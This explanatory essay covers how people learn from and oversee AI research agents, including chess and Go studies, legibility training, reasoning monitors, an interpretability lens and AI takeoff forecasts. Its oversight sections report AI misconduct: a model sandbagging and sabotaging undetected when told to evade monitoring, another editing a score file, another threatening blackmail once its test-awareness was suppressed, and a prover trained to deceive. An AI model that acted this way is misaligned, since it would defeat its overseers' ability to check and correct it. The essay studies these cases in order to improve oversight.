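People can learn part of what an AI system has worked out for itself, but this takes effort, and they still miss much of it. Top chess players picked up ideas from a program that had learned by playing itself, and professional Go players improved once they could examine a program's analysis behind each move. Research agents are harder to follow because results come slowly and success is harder to define. In at least one leading model, written reasoning has also become a less reliable indication of what the model is doing.

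### Right choices with the wrong explanation

People who recommend an experiment usually explain why, so judgment that a model learns from human writing tends to come with reasons. But an outcome reward is only a number, and a model trained on it to propose experiments can learn which changes raise the reward without learning why.

Suppose an agent proposes a longer warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. The change lowers the loss, and the agent explains that a longer warm-up keeps early training stable. That explanation is true of warm-ups in general, but the agent may have proposed the change because nearly all the training recipes it learned from had short warm-ups, so lengthening them kept earning a reward.

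If an agent says it wants a longer warm-up because early training is unstable, an overseer who accepts that explanation will expect it to lengthen the warm-up only in such cases. If the agent is actually acting out of habit, it will make the same proposal for a stable recipe and give the same reason. Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't correct this mismatch, because a good result reinforces the whole proposal, including any false explanation.

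Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, distinguish explainability from legibility. An explanation describes how a model reached its answer, while a reader can check a legible answer however the model reached it. An overseer can check the warm-up proposal by running the experiment, but the result won't show why the agent chose that proposal.

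### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best-studied cases of people learning from a system that taught itself come from games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

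They represented each idea as a vector, a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line it had considered. They looked for a vector *v* with few non-zero entries such that

*v* · *z*_chosen ≥ *v* · *z*_rejected

at every step, where *z* is the network's activity in the position reached. If *v* represents gaining space, the chosen line should always score at least as high on space as the rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

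A vector could satisfy this condition without affecting AlphaZero's decisions, so Schut and colleagues tested vectors for known strategic themes by shifting the network's activity along them. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes, which is evidence that such vectors can influence its moves.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. To test whether each idea was teachable, they took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose AlphaZero's move in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the idea only if the network improved more than it did after training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, though some of those removed probably applied to only one position or were already familiar to the earlier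 network. A further filter removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas, keeping those that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games could.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred line for each puzzle and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

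| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. All four saw AlphaZero's lines, so the study can't show whether they improved by learning from those lines, through practice, or because the second set of puzzles was easier.

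The players' comments are better evidence that some of them understood the ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated the bishop. The advance weakened the opposing king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but afterwards explained correctly why provoking the pawn helped. This player first missed all four puzzles for that idea, then solved two of the four new ones.

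People can also make the right choice without fully understanding the reason for it, and they may then fail to make the same choice in a similar situation. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed the quiet queen move that was part of the plan, and later rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on the same idea.

### How professional Go changed

Evidence from Go covers far more people. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move, it measured how far the player's estimated chance of winning fell below what a strong program's best move would have given. The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points.

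AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but players could see only its moves. From October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero also showed how they evaluated a position and how they would answer other moves. Human play improved after these programs became available, and Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that seeing the reasoning mattered. The programs also let players practise and ask about any position, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the reasoning.

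*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

The players seem to have learned something more general than a list of the program's moves, though memorisation may explain part of their improvement. Move quality rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's first choice. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line, and between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of openings had become new by move 21.

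Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, also found a change in style. They measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another. This dependence increased in professional games, making them closer in this respect to games between strong programs. But the increase began after 2008, when programs much weaker than AlphaGo were appearing, so AlphaGo can't account for all of it. People also didn't master the more complex style as well as programs did. Human error rates climbed through the late middlegame as fights accumulated, while the error rates of programs seemed to stay low.

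### What games leave out

A professional game of Go has about 216 moves, and a program can grade each one. An agent running ten-day experiments one after another would need about six years to make that many choices, and there is no superhuman judge to grade them. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because its answers are much easier to verify than those at the frontier of science or medicine.

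Players of a game also agree on what counts as winning. Researchers have no such agreed standard for a good experiment. One that lowers the loss may still have been a poor use of a month, and one that fails may usefully redirect a whole project. An overseer who disagrees with an agent therefore can't easily find out which of them is wrong.

A lesson about training recipes may be out of date before anyone has extracted it from an agent, tested it and taught it to colleagues, whereas the rules of Go don't change. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study were also among the few people who could follow ideas at that level, and each studied only three or four ideas.

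### Written lessons and trained weights

An overseer can read and edit a written library of lessons. Wei and colleagues' system helps by interpreting each result separately from what the agent expected, and by tagging lessons by type, such as ineffective methods or diagnosed errors.

Overseers don't have this kind of access when the judgment is stored in weights. They can count how often LM2LM's trained proposer suggests a Muon-type optimizer, but they can't tell from the count why it does so. If a measurement that led to this habit turned out to be wrong, the surest remedy would be to retrain the proposer without that measurement.

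Even a readable library doesn't show how the agent uses it, because the model's weights still determine which entries matter and what follows from them. In Qin and colleagues' test, unrelated lesson cards raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's final score as much as relevant ones did. An overseer who had read only the relevant cards could easily have attributed the gain to their findings, when it had some other cause.

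### Training for answers that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to make a model's answers easier to check. They trained language models on school math problems with known answers. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy rose, but people with limited time found the solutions harder to check.

Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover sometimes had a "helpful" role, which rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sometimes a "sneaky" role, which rewarded wrong solutions that convinced it. A solution that fit the role always earned more than one that didn't, however convincing either was. In the helpful role, for example, a correct solution that the verifier rated 0.2 earned more than a wrong one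 it rated 0.9. The two models trained in alternating rounds, so the verifier kept seeing new kinds of misleading solutions.

Over the rounds of training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although training used only a small model as the reader. The helpful prover became more accurate than it was before training, but remained less accurate than the version rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax." People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the method also produces a model skilled at deceiving people.

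In principle, a research proposer could play the same game. A smaller model would read its argument for an experiment and predict whether the experiment will work, and the measured gain would show whether the prediction was right. This would require many real experimental results. It would also reward arguments that help a reader judge the experiment, which may not be the proposer's reasons for choosing it.

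### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and overseers can monitor it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that this monitoring has become harder. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes incriminating information less often. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

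These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, deliberate underperformance would be especially hard to notice in research, because an agent that picks a mediocre experiment and gives a plausible reason looks like an agent with mediocre taste. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

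Future designs could leave overseers less reasoning to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

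Anthropic has tried to read reasoning that a model never writes. Its July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds concepts the model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. For each layer of the network, the lens uses

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

where *h* is the activity at that layer and *h*_final is the activity at the last layer, from which the model produces words. *J* therefore estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the words that follow, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applying it to the current activity gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that the lens picks out the J-space.

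*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes tests of whether these concepts cause the model's answers. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space before it answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation."

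An overseer could use the same kind of replacement to test a research agent's stated reason. If the agent attributes a proposal to unstable training, removing that concept from its activity should change the proposal. The method needs access to the model's internals, which the lens captures only approximately. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

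Well-practised skills also seem to bypass the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This limit may matter more for learned judgment, because a proposer that has made thousands of rewarded proposals might choose experiments in the same automatic way. Nobody has shown that this happens with research judgment, but if it does, the lens would reveal less as the agent gained experience.

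Training may be able to bring a model's stated reasons and silent reasoning closer together. Anthropic trained a model on what to write when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in the task itself. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, and words such as "honest" appeared in the J-space during uninterrupted tasks. Removing those concepts largely undid the improvement, which suggests they had helped cause it.

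### Checks on a research agent

Overseers can also test an agent's judgment from the outside, for example by keeping unalterable cards that pair each prediction with its outcome. The robot-navigation system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* keeps such cards. One component of that system stores the user's research preferences as a network of linked statements and makes all the subjective judgments, while specialised agents do only mechanical work.

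A person can read the preferences in this design, but they come from the user rather than from experimental results. The design therefore avoids part of the oversight problem by giving up some of what Silver and Sutton hope agents will discover. The cards would still be useful for an agent with learned judgment because they would show whether its predictions came true, though not how it reached them.

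An overseer can learn more from an agent's predictions when they include probabilities, which can be scored over time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the change helped and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the change helps and 0.64 if it doesn't. If half of all changes help, an agent that always forecasts 0.5 averages 0.25. An agent that forecasts either 0.9 or 0.1, and is right nine times in ten, averages 0.09.

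An overseer needs about 64 forecasts to distinguish an agent that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, if the difference has to equal two standard errors. Collecting that many takes about five days at the pace of TasteVal experiments, but 21 months if each experiment lasts ten days and they run one after another. An agent can also improve its score by choosing experiments with obvious results, so the overseer should have another model forecast the same experiments for comparison, as Kanke did with fresh copies in *rTaste*.

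To test a stated reason, an overseer can remove it from the situation and see whether the choice changes. For the warm-up proposal, the overseer can show the agent the same recipe with a training log in which the early loss is smooth. If the agent proposes a longer warm-up in 60 of 100 attempts with the unstable log and in 58 of 100 with the smooth one, instability had little effect on the choice. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require training a model. Its result can mislead if the agent had several good reasons, since removing one might leave the choice unchanged even if that reason influenced it.

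### Is a good track record enough?

One position is that an overseer who has seen an agent choose well many times doesn't need to know how it does so. Researchers already trust Go programs on this basis. Shin and colleagues used the program KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves. Their conclusions depend on its strength, which people can verify from its results without understanding its evaluations. Demanding an explanation for every choice could also mean rejecting ideas people would not have had themselves. Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, an answer's correctness matters more than whether people understand how the model reached it.

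This argument works for tasks like those in the proposer's record. A proposer that has lowered validation loss on hundreds of unfamiliar recipes has earned some trust on the next one. The opposing position is that such a record is weak evidence of how the proposer will do on tasks nobody can check. These include much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A central question in that field is whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere, and neither the proposer nor its overseers can learn the answer from validation loss.

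In Anthropic's work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect but misleading record on one test, partly because it recognised the test. The model had a chance to blackmail an executive in a staged scenario and never did. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails, and when the researchers suppressed those concepts, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

Most models performed at chance level when judging AI safety proposals on *TASTE*. This is another reason for caution, although the researchers whose preferences set the standard often disagreed with each other.

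Researchers can make some of these tasks checkable by planting the answer. Anthropic tried its lens on a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code, and words such as "secretly" appeared in the J-space even on ordinary coding requests. An agent that designs audits could build a track record on many models with planted flaws. That record would justify trusting its audits of other models only to the extent that accidental flaws resemble planted ones.

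## What do forecasts of AI takeoff assume about experience and research taste?

Takeoff forecasts predict how quickly AI will improve once AI systems do most of the research. The most detailed one, the AI Futures Model, assumes that research taste rises automatically with general capability. It has no term for what agents learn from their own experiments. If agents have to build taste by running experiments, progress would accelerate less than the forecast implies and might slow down.

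### Getting more from each experiment

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) forecasts AI development by simulating it in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI systems improve themselves, possibly as far as superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

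The speed of software progress depends on research effort, which is taste multiplied by experiment throughput:

research effort = *T* × *X*.

Taste, *T*, is the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Throughput, *X*, combines coding labour with the compute available for experiments. With compute fixed, faster coding raises throughput only up to a ceiling. The forecasters are very unsure where that ceiling lies, and their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. Near the ceiling, any further speed-up has to come mainly from better taste.

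The median researcher has a taste of 1 on the forecast's scale, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. If all of a company's researchers had a taste of 3.7, the same experiments would produce 3.7 times as much research effort. The forecast assumes that AI systems replace the humans they surpass, and that the company's taste is the average taste of the researchers who remain. Thomas Kwa, who summarised the equations in a comment on the post, suspects that this average undervalues the very best researchers, because they set the direction for everyone else.

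### The taste-only singularity

A taste-only singularity is a feedback loop in which better research taste alone makes progress faster and faster, without more compute or better coding. Whether it happens depends on two numbers, *β* and *m*.

Software efficiency, *S*, measures how much AI developers get from a given amount of compute. If *S* rises from 1 to 10, they can train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. It grows according to

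d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *T* × *X*.

Dividing both sides by *S* gives its growth rate, *S*^(−*β*) × *T* × *X*. The higher *β* is, the more research effort each further improvement takes, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Taste depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by *S*. Each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of taste. If training compute is fixed, effective compute rises only with *S*, so taste is proportional to *S*^*m*. Throughput is also fixed in this case, which leaves

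growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*m* − *β*).

Growth accelerates if *m* is greater than *β*, because taste then improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and slows if *m* is smaller. The table shows an invented example of each case. In both, *β* is 0.3 and *S* takes 12 months to double for the first time.

| | *m* = 0.4 | *m* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Sixth doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
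| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

With *m* at 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into about 15 years, which is why the forecasters call this a singularity. The full forecast adds limits on taste and intelligence, so growth eventually slows.

Kokotajlo and colleagues track doublings of research speed instead of doublings of *S*. If only taste improves, research speed doubles when taste does, and *S* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*m*) for that to happen. Each doubling of research speed then takes

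2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the last. The forecasters' calculation for the median case has this form, with 0.315 in the place of *β* and 0.248 in the place of *m*. Each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, so the median case has no taste-only singularity. *S* would have to rise about 16-fold for taste to double once.

The forecast is very uncertain. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations that use the parameter ranges of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new forecast is less aggressive mainly because it assumes that AIs' research taste improves more slowly.

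Takeoff can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the full forecast also includes growth in compute and improvements in coding. In 43% of Lifland's simulations, the step from an automated coder to superintelligence takes less than three years. His own estimate is 60%, partly because the forecast leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

### Where the value of *m* comes from

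Nobody has directly measured how much research taste improves with effective compute in a company's own research, so the forecasters based their estimate on how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human performance on various other measures. They expressed the result in standard deviations of human ability, then converted it into the value of an experiment.

The figure of 3.7 for a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median implies that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. If an AI system gains *r* standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute, *m* is about 0.18 × *r*. The median *m* of 0.248 therefore implies a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. With *β* at 0.315, a taste-only singularity would need a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations.

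Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* separately estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations of professional skill, with "huge error bars". That would put *m* at 0.22, well below the threshold. But this figure is for skill in a profession generally, and it assumes that the same increase in compute also brings three times as many copies of the AI system and a 1.25-fold gain in speed. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the forecast's median is reasonable, but both are based largely on judgment.

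The conversion is least certain above the human range. Twelve respondents' answers to a survey by the forecasters imply that each standard deviation adds about as much taste near the top of the human range as it does across the whole upper half. This supports the formula for human researchers. For an AI system nine standard deviations above the median, the formula gives a taste of about 50, but Kwa says he has no idea whether such a system would find ideas 50 times as good.

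In this part of the forecast, experience affects taste only indirectly. A company that ran more experiments would improve its software faster, which would raise its effective compute, and taste would rise with effective compute. But an agent that had learned from a million experimental records would have the same taste as one that had learned from none, if both had the same effective compute. The forecast also implicitly assumes that training data improves as fast as algorithms do. Lifland thinks data could be a tighter constraint, and lengthened his own timelines partly for this reason.

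Later updates have mostly concerned when coding will be automated. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added ways to estimate that date from AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. An earlier date means taste becomes the main constraint sooner, but it doesn't show how quickly taste will improve afterwards.

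### If taste goes out of date

One commenter on the forecast objects that it treats taste as a general ability. Like Sourbut, the commenter sees taste as a stock that builds up through experiments and loses value as the research frontier moves. Textbooks and expert interviews can give an agent a good start, but they don't keep its taste current.

A simple equation can illustrate the objection. It is not part of the AI Futures Model, and its numbers are invented. Suppose taste changes each year by

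*e* × *X* − *δ* × *g* × *T*.

The first term is the gain from experience, where *X* is the number of experiments and *e* is how much taste the agent gains from each. The second is the loss as the frontier moves, where *g* is the growth rate of *S* and *δ* sets how quickly old taste becomes obsolete. If *δ* is 1 and the agent runs no new experiments, its taste halves each time *S* doubles.

Gains and losses balance when *T* equals *eX*/(*δg*). If the frontier moves twice as fast, the same number of experiments can sustain only half as much taste. This slows takeoff, because better taste speeds up progress, and faster progress makes existing taste obsolete sooner.

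Putting this equation into the forecast's formula for software progress, with compute and throughput fixed, gives the long-run results below. *β* is again 0.3.

| How taste improves | Growth rate of *S* after ten doublings, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Automatically with *S*, with *m* at 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Through experience, with *e* doubling 0.4 times per doubling of *S* | 1.4 |
| Through experience, with *e* constant | 0.35 |

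If agents never get better at learning from experiments, growth slows instead of accelerating. If they improve at the same rate as taste did in the original version, growth still accelerates, but more weakly, because taste takes time to build up. Obsolescence lowers the growth rate but doesn't change whether that rate rises or falls over time. In the middle row, setting *δ* to 1 makes growth about half as fast, at every level of *S*, as it would be if taste never went out of date.

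The outcome therefore depends largely on whether agents learn more from each experiment as they become more capable. Kokotajlo considers poor data efficiency and difficulty learning continually after training the two most plausible limitations of current AI systems. He thinks AI could reach human level in both areas within a few years, but he isn't sure.

He also suggests that AI companies could make up for inefficient learning by pooling the experience of all their deployed agents, which raises *e* in the illustration. This could produce a large jump in taste, but once every agent has access to every record, further gains have to come from better learning or from new experiments, and a fixed amount of compute limits how many new experiments the agents can run.

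Another reply is that taste comes mostly from general capability, as Jaffe and Sherburn suggest. Newer models score much higher on TasteVal even though every run starts afresh, which is good evidence that taste can improve without a record of earlier runs, the kind of experience the commenter has in mind. However, newer models have usually also trained on newer papers and code, which contain the results of other people's experiments. Human researchers may have been keeping the models' taste current, and they would do less of this if AI systems took over the research. We can't tell from past trends whether taste improved because of general capability or because of newer training data.

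### What happens with TasteVal's rate

Forecasters previously had to use their own judgment to set how fast taste improves. TasteVal provides a direct estimate of that rate for experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its compute multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since.

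Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling of taste about every 8 points. Replacing this with 4.6 has a large effect on the forecast, averaged over 10,000 simulations:

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

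The change is large because many simulations were already close to the threshold. Going from 8 points to 4.6 makes taste improve about 1.7 times as fast. The same proportional increase would raise the median *m* in the December 2025 forecast from 0.248 to 0.43, above the median *β* of 0.315. Each doubling of research speed would then take about 17% less time than the last, instead of 20% more.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes the recent rate will continue throughout each simulation. But that rate is estimated from models released over less than a year, and its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure. The rate before GPT-5.2 was slower than Kokotajlo assumes, so a return to it would make a taste-only singularity less likely.

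The calculation also assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing worthwhile problems, improve as fast as the parts it does measure. Models' weak performance on *TASTE* and *rTaste* gives reason to doubt this, although those benchmarks don't measure a comparable rate of improvement. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems, the new figures are too aggressive.

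Finally, the rate has to carry over from TasteVal's tasks to AI companies' own research. It could be too low for companies that run many experiments in parallel, or too high where feedback is slow or unclear. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, both models' multipliers fell by similar proportions. That gives no sign that the rate of improvement differs without the score, but two models and four tasks are too few to rule it out.

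TasteVal's rate doesn't settle the dispute over experience either. It measures how taste improved while people were still doing much of the research and publishing the results. An agent that learned from its own records, as LM2LM's proposer did, might improve faster than the trend, or more slowly if it worked with methods nobody had written about.

### Forecasts without a separate measure of taste

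Other forecasts don't model taste separately. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden summarise the feedback loop with a single number, *r*, the returns to software research. After AI systems take over the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The value of *r* falls if ideas quickly become harder to find, or if researchers working in parallel add little because they get in each other's way. It also falls as software approaches the limits of algorithmic efficiency.

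The ratio *m*/*β* has the same role in a taste-only singularity, and is about 0.79 in the AI Futures Model's median case. Davidson and Houlden base their estimates mainly on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen, and convert improvements into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer to estimate taste directly because they expect it to drive any takeoff that happens without extra compute. Historical efficiency trends measure real progress, but that progress came from human researchers who gained experience as they worked, so the trends can't show whether AI systems would keep learning at the same pace.

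A simpler forecast does without superhuman taste altogether. Kwa works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and in February 2026 he reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, software efficiency grows according to

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*).

Here *L* is human research labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, so automating 99% of the work multiplies effective labour by 100. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and compute. With *α* at 0.2, a value within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of only about 2.5.

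This forecast also has a feedback loop because *f* rises with effective compute. When *f* is close to 1, effective labour grows as *S*^*v*, where *v* is the speed of automation. If compute and the human workforce stay fixed, the growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*αv* − *β*), so *αv* takes the place of *m*. In Kwa's ranges, *αv* is at most 0.23 and *β* is at least 0.3, so growth slows in every simulation unless companies add compute or people.

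Even so, in the median simulation AI automates more than 99% of AI research in 2032, and in most simulations research output grows 300 to 3,000 times by 2035. Much of that increase comes from growing compute. Kwa concludes that extremely powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s even if AI systems never develop superhuman taste. He built the forecast in about 15 hours, and its parameters are mostly educated guesses. The forecast does not cover takeoff itself, and he notes that superhuman taste could make progress much faster after AI has taken over the research.

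*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, treats AI progress as a network of feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For example, if 1% more capability produced 0.5% more research, and 1% more research produced 1.5% more capability, the product would be 0.75. Each trip around the loop would then produce a smaller gain than the last, and the process would die out. If the product were above 1, the process would sustain itself.

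Cunningham and colleagues estimate that current feedback loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. For acceleration to sustain itself, one more point of ECI would have to raise research effort by about 15.4%, and they estimate that it now raises effort by about 9%. They leave research taste for future work.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to this calculation. A doubling every 4.6 points raises the value of experimental compute by about 15.1% per point, which would fall just short of the threshold even if AI-directed experiments took the whole research budget. The rest of the budget pays for AI researchers, who also become more productive as they improve. With both effects included, the loop is self-sustaining if the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their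 range is above that level.

This result holds only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the budget still pays human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that the original estimate of researcher quality doesn't already include taste. If it does, the same improvement is counted twice.

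Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capability. AI systems might become very good at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. An agent that learns from its own experiments runs this risk because it learns to improve whatever those experiments measure. For example, a proposer rewarded for lower validation loss on small models could speed up that kind of research considerably, but its experience would contribute much less to a broad takeoff if the lower losses didn't improve performance elsewhere.
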